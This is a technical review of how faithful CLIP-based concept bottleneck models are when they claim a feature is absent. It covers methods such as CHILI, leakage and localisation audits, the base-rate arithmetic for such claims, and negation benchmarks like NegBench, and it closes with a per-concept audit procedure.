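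The labels for CUB are another weak point. Kazmierczak and colleagues had no human annotations of where their concepts appear in the bird photographs, so they used Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for whatever a phrase describes. Random detector errors put some images in the wrong group and shrink the difference between the groups. This can't explain the results on the other two datasets, because MonumAI came with part annotations and those for ImageNet came from a separate dataset, PartImageNet++.

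### CHILI, a correction for context

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried to remove the context from the score. Their method, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), works on CLIP models whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer. Such an encoder contains many attention heads, components that collect information from the patches of the image. The final image vector is largely a sum of what each head in each layer takes from each patch. The score is a dot product, so it splits up in the same way:

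$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h}(T) + \epsilon,$$

where $A_{i,l,h}(T)$ is the contribution of patch $i$ through head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ collects the remaining terms. For one head, the contributions of all patches form a map of the image.

CHILI first smooths each map with a median filter. Vision Transformers tend to use a few patches to store information about the whole image, and the filter removes these isolated spikes. It then gives each head a weight based on how well its map matches the outline of the concept in a set of annotated images:

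$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\right].$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the map's active region and the true outline, divided by the total area they cover together. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight grows with overlap. A head whose map never overlaps with the concept gets weight 0. The corrected score is the weighted sum of the smoothed maps, and it replaces the original score in the bottleneck.

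| Dataset | AUC within the class, original score | AUC within the class, CHILI | Class accuracy, original score | Class accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |

The correction lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point and improves detection on all three datasets, but detection is still poor. If scores for images with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.596 allows a cut-off that classifies about 57% of each group correctly. On CUB, the figure is about 52%. Locate-then-correct, an earlier correction that also works on attention heads, did almost as well on CUB, with an AUC of 0.532.

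The gain is probably modest partly because each head has a single weight for all images. A head that finds tails in most photographs of cats keeps its high weight even when the tail is out of frame and the head responds to something else. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully separate object from context, and that their method ignores the effect of earlier layers on later ones. CHILI also needs outlines of the concepts in the training images, so it requires some of the labelling work that people used CLIP to avoid.

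### Concepts from foundation models against human labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared bottlenecks built with large pretrained models to an ordinary one trained on human concept labels. They gave every bottleneck the same list of concepts, taken from the human annotations, so that a poor result could not be due to a bad list. Besides CUB, they used CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, and Shapes3d, which contains computer-generated scenes with a single object.

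They first checked the concept labels obtained from CLIP. Because CLIP gives no yes-or-no answers, they trained a small classifier for each concept on CLIP's vectors. The results therefore depend partly on those classifiers and don't directly test a cut-off on the similarity score. On CUB, average precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) was 0.53 and average recall (the share of true cases found) was 0.58. If these macro averages give "present" and "absent" equal weight, as is usual for yes-or-no labels, guessing would achieve a recall of 0.50. CLIP did a little better on the faces, with precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65, and much worse on the computer-generated scenes, with 0.32 and 0.30.

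Weak concepts did little harm to classification. On CUB, Label-free CBM reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.68 for the species, compared with 0.69 for the bottleneck with human labels. For the concepts themselves, Debole and colleagues report AUCs of 0.25 and 0.91, respectively. The 0.25 is hard to take literally, since it would mean that, averaged over 112 concepts, images without a concept score higher than images with it three times out of four. The AUCs are better used to compare the two models than as probabilities of a correct ranking.

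The 0.91 also may not show that the ordinary bottleneck can detect when a part is missing. Debole and colleagues appear to have used the species-wide labels by Koh and colleagues, since the number of concepts, 112, is the same. If so, a model could score well by recognising the species. The 0.91 would still show that the label-free scores follow the human concepts less closely than the ordinary bottleneck's do.

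On CelebA, the task was to predict the label "male" or "female" from 39 other attributes. Label-free CBM reached an F1 score of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 of the bottleneck with human labels, although its concept AUC was only 0.41, compared with 0.75. Debole and colleagues tested one possible explanation, leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept itself doesn't provide. They sorted the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They then trained one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the class better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leakage of Label-free CBM was 0.53 on the faces and 0.64 on the computer-generated scenes.

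The measure was only 0.01 on CUB. But it counts only the cases in which the scores beat the true values, and labels that are identical for a whole species identify the species very well. If the labels were like this, a value near zero would be weak evidence that the scores contain no information about the species.

### High accuracy without correct concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses images whose concepts are known exactly. Each image in its synthetic dataset, Elements, shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. Label-free CBM with CLIP's scores classified 99% of the images correctly, but only 56% of its concept values were right.

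They then replaced the trained final layer with a fixed rule that gives the correct class whenever the concept values are correct. Accuracy fell from 99% to 54%. The trained layer had evidently learned to compensate for consistent errors in the concept values. A reader of the explanation doesn't know about this compensation and assumes the values are correct.

One might expect errors in CLIP's scores to average out over many training images. Schmalwasser and colleagues derived when this happens. Let $c^*(x)$ be the true concept values of image $x$, $\tilde c(x)$ the values that CLIP supplies and $f(x)$ the features of the network underneath the concept layer. For a broad family of linear concept layers, training on CLIP's values gives the same result as training on the true ones if

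$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\right] = 0.$$

The condition is that the error for each concept, multiplied by each feature and averaged over the images, must be zero. Errors unrelated to the features meet it. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the true labels in Elements, the concept layer still got 98% of the concept values right. Concept hallucination violates the condition. If CLIP gives "tail" a high score in every photograph of a cat, its errors occur in exactly the photographs with cat features, and the concept layer learns those errors even if it is trained on more photographs of cats.

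The CLIP errors in their data were of this harmful kind. On CUB, they compared the CLIP values with human attribute labels for 50 concepts and found that the errors had a statistically significant correlation with the network's features, while errors from randomly flipped labels did not. This shows that the CLIP errors are systematic, but not how often a low score on CUB is wrong.

How can a classifier do so well with bad concepts? A long enough list of scores can preserve most of the information in the image features, whatever the scores are called. Suppose the features $a$ of every image lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $a = Uz$ for some short vector $z$. Let a random matrix $P$ turn them into $K$ meaningless "concept" scores $c = Pa$. If $K$ is at least $m$, the final layer can recover the features exactly:

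$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse of a matrix. It can then classify as if the bottleneck weren't there. Real features only roughly fit this description, but when Schmalwasser and colleagues tried random scores on CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with named concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed the same effect with text. They filled the concept list with random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", and with terms from Roman law. Both lists gave bottlenecks with more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. They trace this to the two linear layers of methods such as Label-free CBM. The concept layer multiplies the features by a matrix $W_c$ and the final layer multiplies the result by $W_f$, which together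 amount to a single matrix $W_f W_c$. They propose a non-linear concept layer, which they say makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. Accuracy would then be a better check on the list as a whole, but it still wouldn't show whether a low value for one concept means the concept is absent.

Nonsense strings are a useful control for the "NOT concept" display. Tapli and colleagues found that the standardised scores of irrelevant concepts roughly follow a bell curve around zero. About half of all images would then have a negative score for a nonsense string such as "yeoxs", and an explanation could list "NOT yeoxs" as a reason for the model's decision. If a real concept's low scores don't predict absence any better than a nonsense string's do, the display should not present that concept as absent.

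### Where the evidence sits in the image

Human concept labels may not solve the problem. Saralajew and colleagues audited bottlenecks trained on CUB's human labels and showed how easily a concept score comes to depend on the species. Their audit also provides tests that work without CLIP, though its figures don't measure CLIP's scores.

The usual labels for whole species agree with the original labels for single photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. In about 12% of all pairs, or nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker who looked at the photograph marked the concept as present but the species label is "absent". An auditor who uses species labels as the truth would therefore count many correct detections as errors and many false claims of absence as correct. The labels for single photographs also contain mistakes.

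Saralajew and colleagues next tested how much the concepts could explain by training classifiers to predict the species from the human concept labels of each photograph. The best reached 37.5%, while an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on the species labels reached about 73%. Something beyond the recorded concepts therefore contributes to the bottleneck's result. This doesn't prove a fault, because the labels are noisy and a score can hold finer detail than a yes or a no.

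To find the source, they limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained the concept layer without the species task and then measured how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the concept scores.

| Part of the image behind each concept score | Species accuracy from the scores | Concept accuracy against species labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 72% | 95.8% |
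| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores carried about as much information about the species as the human labels did. So most of the extra accuracy in the first row appears to come from evidence outside a small patch, although the networks also differ in other ways. Patches can also be too small, since a patch of 9 pixels can't contain the shape of a wing.

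Small patches also don't guarantee that a score depends on the right part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch with the highest score for a concept lay near the part the concept describes. For models trained on species labels, it did in 80% of cases for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. The head identifies the species well, so the models had learned to score belly concepts from the head. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

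Their last test bears most directly on absence. They blurred the part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. The blurred photograph has the same bird, background and framing as the original, which avoids the problem with close-ups. In the model with 33-pixel patches, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than when they blurred a random region. Here too the head had the largest effect. Blurring it lowered the scores of its concepts by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts. They ran the same test on a concept embedding model, a variant that stores a vector for each concept in addition to its score. Its scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034, even though blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

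According to Saralajew and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues deleted the region of a concept and found that its score in a label-free bottleneck kept 87–90% of its value. This suggests that the scores barely depend on the concept, but a percentage is hard to interpret on a scale without a meaningful zero. In the CUB figures above, a species without the concept scores only 18% lower than one with it. If Jeon and colleagues measured raw similarities, a loss of 10–13% could be more than half of the usable range. An auditor should express the drop as a share of the gap between images with and without the concept.

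### What the scores are still good for

A bottleneck can still be a good classifier despite this. Context is evidence about the class, and removing it with CHILI made the models slightly less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the concepts alone can't separate the classes. They agree that leakage can be harmless, as long as one knows where the extra information comes from.

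A score that follows the species can support correct claims of absence. Warblers don't have long pointed beaks, so a low score for that concept will usually be correct for a warbler. But the claim then rests on knowledge of the species, and it will be wrong for a bird that differs from its species in that feature. This may be enough for a user who wants to know what is typical of the predicted species, but it doesn't help a user check the prediction against the photograph, because the concept score isn't independent evidence.

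Some concepts may also have much better scores than the averages suggest. In the synthetic images, the fixed rule still identified the right class 54% of the time with CLIP's scores, compared with less than 3% for guessing. That would be very unlikely unless the scores often favoured the right shape, colour and texture. The low concept accuracy of 56% may partly reflect a poor cut-off, which a few labelled images could correct. Debole and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do better on concepts that often appear in their training data, such as hair colour and eyeglasses. The within-class test covered only nine or ten concepts per dataset, so it could easily have missed exceptions, and an auditor has to look for them one concept at a time.

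### What a low score is worth

Suppose 30% of the photographs show a concept, and the cut-off has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.6, slightly better than the best result with CHILI. Of 1,000 photographs, 300 show the concept, and 120 of those score low. Of the 700 that don't show it, 420 score low. Reading a low score as absence is therefore correct for 420 of the 540 low-scoring photographs, or 78%.

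That sounds useful until one compares it with always guessing "absent", which is right 70% of the time. The score adds eight percentage points. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images with the concept, the probability that a low score is right is

$$\frac{\text{specificity}\times(1-\pi)}{\text{specificity}\times(1-\pi) + (1-\text{sensitivity})\times\pi}.$$

| Share of images with the concept | "Low, so absent" is right | Always guessing "absent" is right |
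|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 95% |
| 30% | 78% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 27% | 20% |

The score detects the concept equally well in every row, but its absence claims are correct far more often when the concept is rare than when it is common. A figure such as "97% of our absence claims are correct" therefore means little without the share of images that contain the concept. The relevant share is among the images the model will be used on. Within a single species, it may be very different from the share in the whole dataset.

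For 95% of low-scoring images to lack the concept, at most about 7% of the images that show it could score low. This assumes that 30% of all images show the concept and that specificity stays at 0.6. In the example, 40% of the images that show the concept score low.

Hidden parts lower the figure further. Suppose the concept is "rosy breast" and the breast is out of view in 200 of the 700 photographs where the concept isn't visible. If these 200 score low as often as the other 500, they account for 120 of the 540 low scores. "No rosy breast is visible" is still true for 78% of the low scores, but only 300 of the 540, or 56%, come from photographs that plainly show a breast of another colour and so support the statement "the bird has no rosy breast".

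### What to report for each concept

An average over all concepts would hide both the good scores and the useless ones. Four of the checks that Saralajew and colleagues recommend concern the bottleneck as a whole: the accuracy that a simple classifier can reach from the concept scores alone, the class information stored elsewhere in the model, the accuracy that the human labels support, and tests of location or blurring. For a claim of absence, an audit should also report the following for each concept:

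- The exact prompt, the model and the cut-off, with the cut-off chosen on different images from those in the test.
- The number of images in which a person found the concept present, plainly absent or hidden, and who did the looking. About 90 images with the concept are enough to estimate a sensitivity near 0.6 to within ten percentage points. CUB has only about 59 photographs per species, so an auditor will usually have to combine comparisons from several species, making each comparison within one species first.
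- The AUC within classes and the AUC between classes, as separate numbers with their margins of error.
- The share of low scores among present, absent and hidden cases. If hidden cases score as low as absent ones, the score can't tell the two apart.
- The drop in the score after blurring the part, compared with the drop after blurring an equally large region elsewhere.
- The probability that a low score is right at the share of images expected in use, next to the result of always guessing "absent" and the result for a nonsense prompt.

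If the last comparison shows no clear gain, the explanation should leave out "NOT" for that concept. The score can stay in the classifier, where it may still help identify the species, but a claim that the feature is absent would need evidence from another source, such as an object detector or a person who looks at the photograph.

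## Testing whether an encoder tells "X" from "no X"

The audit described so far uses only affirmative prompts. Scoring images against a negated prompt, such as "no red head", also requires checking that the encoder treats it differently from "a red head". CLIP-style models do poorly on nearly all of the published benchmarks for this. But the benchmarks don't all measure the same thing, and on some of them a model can score almost 100% without handling negation correctly.

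### Comparing texts or comparing images

Some benchmarks give the encoder one image and several texts and check whether the correct text gets the highest similarity score. Others give it one text and several images and check whether the correct image comes first. An encoder can choose perfectly between texts and still fail when it ranks images. Suppose its only response to the word "no" is to lower the score by a fixed amount $d$:

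$$S(I,\text{"no X"}) = S(I,\text{"X"}) - d.$$

If $d$ is positive, this encoder scores "a red head" higher than "no red head" for every photograph. It therefore gets every question right in a benchmark whose negated texts are all false. But subtracting the same amount from every image's score doesn't change the order of the images, so a search for "no red head" would return the birds with the most obvious red heads first.

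Image ranking is the better guide for a bottleneck because Label-free CBM standardises each concept's scores over the training images. This removes $d$ and leaves only how the images compare with each other for a given text.

### The first benchmarks

The "existence" test in VALSE, a 2022 benchmark, pairs an image with two captions, one saying that an object is present and the other that there is none. Either can be true. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured accuracies between 64.6% and 71.0% for four sizes of CLIP, with the smallest model doing best. Guessing would get about 50%. They point out that the test is narrow, since its only negation word is "no" and it negates only the existence of an object.

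CREPE and CC-Neg have a more serious flaw. In both, the caption with the negation is always wrong, so a model can find the answer by avoiding the word "no". According to Park and colleagues, even a model that never sees the image can beat vision-language models on these benchmarks. *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) reports CC-Neg scores of 65.7% for the smallest CLIP and 99.7% for CoN-CLIP, a version that other researchers fine-tuned on captions of this type. The encoder with a fixed $d$ would get 100%, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that CoN-CLIP understands negation.

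### How NegBench builds its questions

NegBench, the benchmark by Alhamoud and colleagues, avoids this flaw by making some negated captions true and others false. Its 79,239 questions come in 18 variations and cover photographs, videos, computer-generated images and chest X-rays.

Each question needs an object that is in the image and one that is not. For the photographs, which come from the COCO and VOC2007 datasets, existing object labels show what is present. Alhamoud and colleagues counted which objects often appear together, then chose an absent object that usually accompanies the visible ones. For a kitchen table without a fork, a fork is a better choice than a giraffe, whose absence would be too easy to recognize. For material without object labels, a language model proposed absent objects and an object detector checked that they were missing.

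The captions started as fixed templates, such as "There is no x in the image" placed before or after the original caption. The language model LLaMA 3.1 then rephrased them, and NegBench includes both versions. The labels and the detector help prevent false claims about objects, but they don't show whether the rephrasing preserved the meaning. Also, if the detector overlooks a small fork, the benchmark counts a false "no fork" caption as true.

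### Retrieval with negation

In the retrieval task, the encoder ranks a collection of images by how well they match a caption that mentions something absent. Recall@5 is the share of captions whose own image is among the first five results. On COCO, adding the negation to captions lowered recall@5 by 6.8 percentage points for OpenAI's CLIP, from 54.8% to 48.0%, and by 7.6 and 7.7 points for two CLIP models trained on other data.

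This drop is smaller than one might expect from a model that ignores "no", because the rest of the caption usually identifies the image. One COCO query describes people making pies at a table and a person beside a wall of pots and pans, and adds that there is no fork. An encoder can find this picture from the pies and pans. The words "no fork" may move a few pictures with forks up the ranking, but most of those won't show anyone making pies.

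Alhamoud and colleagues therefore created HardNeg-Syn, a harder set whose images are hard negatives for each other. For each of many objects, such as an armadillo, LLaMA 3.1 wrote a background and a companion object, such as a cactus. Stable Diffusion then generated one picture of the armadillo next to a cactus and one of the armadillo without it, and a detector checked both. The set has 10,000 images according to the benchmark's list of tasks, but 10,000 pairs according to the main text.

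The rest of the caption helps much less here, because both pictures show an armadillo in the same kind of place. Recall@5 fell by 23.0 points for NegCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned to be more sensitive to word order and sentence structure, and by 18.0 points for CoN-CLIP. The control isn't perfect, because the generator made each picture from its own prompt and the two may also differ in details other than the cactus.

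### Multiple choice, and why 3% is below chance

In the multiple-choice task, the encoder scores one image against four captions. The correct caption can be affirmative ("A"), negated ("not B") or hybrid ("A but not B"). The three wrong captions are hard negatives that describe an absent object as present or a visible one as absent. Guessing would get 25%. Of the five models in the main comparison, OpenAI's CLIP did best, with 39% on COCO. Most of the others were close to 25%.

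The averages combine question types on which CLIP's accuracy is very different. On VOC2007, CLIP got 82% of the affirmative questions right but only 3% of the negated ones. Random guessing would score much higher than 3%, so something must be biasing CLIP towards wrong answers. One VOC2007 question, about a picture that contains a motorbike and no person, shows how this happens.

| Caption | True? | Objects it names |
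|---|---|---|
| There is no person | Yes | Person |
| There is a person but no motorbike | No | Person, motorbike |
| There is a person | No | Person |
| There is no motorbike | No | Motorbike |

An encoder that ignores "no" compares the picture with the objects in the last column. The best match is "motorbike", so it picks the caption that negates "motorbike". It is unlikely to pick the correct caption, which names only an object that isn't in the picture. The same error can occur whenever a wrong option negates a visible object, so the encoder's mistakes on these questions are systematic rather than random.

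This is affirmation bias. The name can mislead, because a model with this bias doesn't prefer affirmative sentences. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the CLIP models chose negated captions too often, because two thirds of the questions have no correct affirmative option and a false caption such as "no motorbike" names an object that the picture shows.

CLIP's 3% accuracy on the negated questions suggests that its scores for affirmative prompts do depend on the visible objects. If they didn't, it would have got about 25% right. To do as badly as it did, CLIP had to score "motorbike" as a better fit for the picture than "person". Context alone is unlikely to explain this, because the absent object often accompanies the visible one. However, the result concerns whole objects such as motorbikes, and compares two words on one picture. It doesn't show how low the score for "person" must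 be before one can conclude that nobody is there, and it provides little evidence about small parts such as a bird's beak.

*HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results for the same CLIP model by question type: 69.2% on affirmative questions, 6.9% on negated ones and 39.5% on hybrid ones. It doesn't name the dataset, but the reported average of 39.4% suggests that it is COCO. NegBench gives 39.2% for this model on COCO but 16.3% in its appendix. Given the *HANCLIP* average, the higher figure seems to be the right one for the standard test. Anyone comparing encoders should check the result on negated questions separately, because a model can average well above 25% and still fail nearly all of them.

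### Larger and newer encoders

Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement as models grew from 86 million to 632 million parameters. SigLIP and AIMV2, a newer model that was among the best on many other tasks, did no better either. LLaVA, a chatbot that can answer questions about images, did much better on the photographs and computer-generated images. It uses a CLIP image encoder but passes the result to a large language model, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how CLIP processes text. LLaVA can't replace CLIP in this role, though, because it processes one image at a time with the candidate captions and doesn't produce vectors to compare across a large collection.

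*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from running NegBench on nine encoders, including EVA-02 and SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP. The table shows some of the results obtained without any correction for negation.

| Encoder | Multiple choice, COCO | Multiple choice, VOC2007 | Recall@5, plain captions | Recall@5, negated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.4% | 27.2% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
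| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 30.2% | 31.9% | 73.2% | 66.8% |
| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 70.9% | 65.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.8% | 31.1% | 72.3% | 65.0% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 25.2% | 24.1% | 77.1% | 71.0% |
| SigLIP2 So400m | 23.9% | 23.8% | 78.0% | 71.5% |

The CLIP models in this table were trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset, rather than OpenAI's data, so the 24.4% doesn't contradict the 39% in NegBench. Both models have the same architecture, so the two results show that training data can matter more than size.

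SigLIP2 So400m has the best recall on negated captions, 13.6 points above the smallest CLIP, but the worst multiple-choice score in the table, slightly below chance. It is better at finding pictures from descriptions, with or without a negation, so recall on negated captions is a poor basis for choosing an encoder to tell "X" from "no X".

Kim and colleagues also built COCO-Confusion, a retrieval test in which matching the rest of the scene doesn't help. For a query such as "a car is present but no traffic light", the collection contains only photographs with a car. Up to 50 of them have no traffic light and up to 50 do. An encoder that ignores the traffic light has no basis for ranking one group above the other, so to score well, it must rank the photographs with traffic lights lower. The test includes 950 such pairs of objects and another 1,740 queries that ask for two objects and exclude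 a third.

The measure is mean average precision, which is 100% if all the correct images come first. On the two-object queries, all nine encoders scored between 61% and 64%, regardless of size. These scores may not be better than chance, because a random order scores roughly the share of correct images in the collection. That share is 50% only if both groups are equally large, which a cap of 50 doesn't guarantee. For the car query, SigLIP2 So400m's top five results all contained a traffic light.

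### Denying what is there and what is missing

Most of these questions concern whole objects, while many concepts in a bottleneck are parts, colours or patterns. The descriptions in NegRefCOCOg, the benchmark by Park and colleagues, use "no", "not" and "without" to negate actions and attributes as well as objects. People wrote them to single out one object among similar ones in the same photograph, such as a man who is not wearing a hat.

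Park and colleagues cut two pieces out of each photograph, one showing the object that fits the description and one showing another object of the same category. Both objects had to be at least 100 pixels high and wide and could not overlap. They enlarged each piece to include some surroundings but not the other object. The encoder passes a comparison if it gives the correct piece the higher score. There are 440 comparisons, and guessing would pass about 50% of them.

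The CLIP models scored between 57.1% and 58.6%, and three sizes of SigLIP scored between 61.6% and 63.2%. With 440 comparisons, each result has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so small differences between encoders mean little. An encoder may also score above 50% without using the negation. For example, if the description also mentions a blue shirt, the encoder can find the right man by that.

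Xu uses NegRefCOCOg and CC-Neg to separate two tasks. In presence-based negation, the caption negates something visible, such as "no beak" for a woodpecker with a visible beak, so it is false and should get a low score. In absence-based negation, the caption negates something that might be expected but is missing, such as "no rosy breast" for a woodpecker with a plain white breast, so it is true and should get a high score.

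Training a model to give false negated captions low scores can teach it to give all negated captions low scores. This is the encoder with a fixed $d$ again: it does perfectly on CC-Neg, but given "a man without a hat" and two men, it picks the one with the hat. Xu compared the published models on both benchmarks. NegationCLIP is the model that Park and colleagues trained on true negated captions, and Omni-NegCLIP is Xu's own, trained on both types. These are the results for the smallest architecture:

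| Model | CC-Neg (presence-based) | NegRefCOCOg (absence-based) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.6% |

According to Xu, models tuned for one task can do worse on the other than untuned CLIP. The figures support this only for CoN-CLIP, which scored below CLIP on NegRefCOCOg in all three architectures, though by only 7 to 12 of the 440 comparisons. NegationCLIP did slightly better than CLIP on CC-Neg in every case, so its training didn't harm presence-based negation.

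A model can pass CC-Neg just by avoiding negated captions, so Omni-NegCLIP's result there shows less than it seems to. Its 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg can't come from that shortcut, but it is less than one point above NegationCLIP's score. Neither benchmark tests whether a model given the texts "a hat" and "no hat" prefers the first for a man wearing a hat and the second for a man without one.

### What recall can't show

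*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) argues that recall is the wrong way to measure whether a model understands negation, partly because it counts only one image as correct for each caption. For example, many photographs in COCO fit a caption about a clean, empty kitchen with nobody in it. If the encoder returns one of these instead of the photograph paired with the caption, recall counts it as a failure.

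Recall also doesn't distinguish between finding the wrong scene and finding the right scene with the unwanted object in it. Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP often returns images unrelated to a negated query, such as a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge". The image may well contain no fridge, but returning it doesn't show that the model understood the query.

NegBench itself contains further evidence for their objection. When Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ordinary captions, without adding negations, recall@5 on negated COCO captions rose from 48.0% to 54.5%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. The model had become better at retrieval in general, and its recall on negated captions improved with it.

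As an alternative, Sammani and colleagues use a multimodal language model, which can answer questions about images, as a judge. A language model first turns the query into two questions. For "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", these would be whether the image shows a supermarket with a shopping cart and whether it shows a cashier. The judge answers the second question only if the answer to the first is yes, and the image counts as correct if the second answer is no. Any image that fits the query can pass, so nobody has to label the collection in advance.

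They applied this to NegBench's COCO captions with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge. The table's last column is the fourth column divided by the third, which gives how often the object was absent when the scene was right.

| Model | Recall@1 | Top image shows the right scene | Right scene and object absent | Object absent if the scene is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24% | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
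| CoN-CLIP | 26% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 37% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP tuned on NegBench's training captions | 28% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

The judge accepts many of the images that count as errors under recall, so CLIP's share of correct top results rises from 24% to 40.3%. Sammani and colleagues conclude that only NegCLIP is clearly better than the original CLIP. But the last column shows that its advantage comes from finding the right scene. When the scene is right, NegCLIP leaves out the unwanted object about as often as CLIP does.

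Even CLIP's 85% doesn't show that it processes "no" correctly. One caption describes a man on a skateboard with no handbag visible. Most photographs of skateboarders contain no handbag, so an encoder that ignored the handbag phrase would usually pass. Interpreting the 85% requires the result for the same query without the negated phrase, since an equal result would mean the negation made no difference.

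For a more direct test, Sammani and colleagues wrote 900 short queries, called SimpleNeg, and used them to search 25,000 images. The top result was correct for 44.9% of queries with CLIP, 46.0% with NegCLIP, 30.7% with CoN-CLIP and 53.1% with the model tuned on NegBench's captions. CoN-CLIP had scored slightly higher than CLIP on the long captions but scored much lower on these queries. The long captions may have hidden its problem by providing enough other words to find the scene.

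Sammani and colleagues also tested unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, where the absence can't be guessed from the context. CLIP's top image was correct for six of the ten queries, while NegCLIP and the model tuned on NegBench's captions were each correct for five. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning on synthetic captions doesn't carry over to new situations, but the difference is only one query.

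The judge can also be wrong, and Sammani and colleagues don't report a comparison with human answers. CLIP scored between 44.9% and 46.9% on SimpleNeg with judges of three sizes, but all three judges belong to the same model family and may share weaknesses. The most worrying error is an overlooked object, because an image with a cashier then passes as one without. For a study of absence, a person should check a sample of the images in which the judge didn't detect the object.

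### Which benchmark to use

Someone who will only use affirmative prompts doesn't need these benchmarks and can choose an encoder by the within-class comparison described earlier.

The negated questions in NegBench are a good first check for anyone who wants to use negated prompts, because a result far below 25% reveals affirmation bias. A high result needs further checking, since a model could achieve it by favouring texts with "no". COCO-Confusion is closer to what a bottleneck does, because it tests how a model ranks images that differ in the excluded object. NegRefCOCOg also covers attributes and actions but has few comparisons. CC-Neg and recall on long negated captions are poor guides for the reasons above.

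None of these benchmarks covers the particular concepts in a bottleneck. An encoder that handles "no traffic light" may still fail on "no rosy breast", so the final choice of encoder should be based on a test with the bottleneck's own concepts.

### A small test for a list of concepts

For each of the 40 attributes in the CelebA collection of faces, Park and colleagues wrote a pair of prompts, such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and the same sentence with "not wearing". CLIP then chose between the two prompts for each photograph. Its average accuracy was 60.8%, with photographs that had the attribute and those that lacked it given equal weight. Guessing would get 50%.

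A choice between two texts depends on the fixed difference $d$ as well as on the images. The following invented scores show why this is a problem:

| Bird in the photograph | "a red head" | "no red head", encoder A | "no red head", encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red head, close up | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Red head, far away | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Brown head | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Grey head | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

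Encoder A always scores "a red head" higher than "no red head", and encoder B always scores it lower, so both get two of the four photographs right. But encoder A ranks the photographs in the same order for both texts, while encoder B reverses the order. Encoder B's scores for "no red head" would therefore be usable in a bottleneck, whereas encoder A's would be higher for the photographs that do show a red head.

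It is therefore better to compare rankings. For each concept, the test has five steps:

1. Collect photographs in which a person has marked the concept as present or plainly absent, from the same class where possible, and leave out those in which the part is hidden.
2. Compute the AUC for the affirmative prompt. If this is close to 0.5, the encoder doesn't detect the concept in these photographs, and there is no ranking for the negated prompt to reverse.
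3. Compute the AUC for the negated prompt with the same labels. If the affirmative prompt has an AUC of 0.90, a full reversal would give about 0.10. A value near 0.90 means that the encoder ignores the negation, and a value near 0.50 means that the negated prompt carries no information about the concept.
4. Repeat the third step with other wordings, such as "without a red head" and "the head is not red". If the result changes a lot, it depends on the wording and may not hold for the prompt one ends up using.
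5. Try a negated prompt about something unrelated, such as "no traffic light". Its AUC should be near 0.5. If it is as low as the AUC for "no red head", the encoder is reacting to the form of the sentence and not to the concept.

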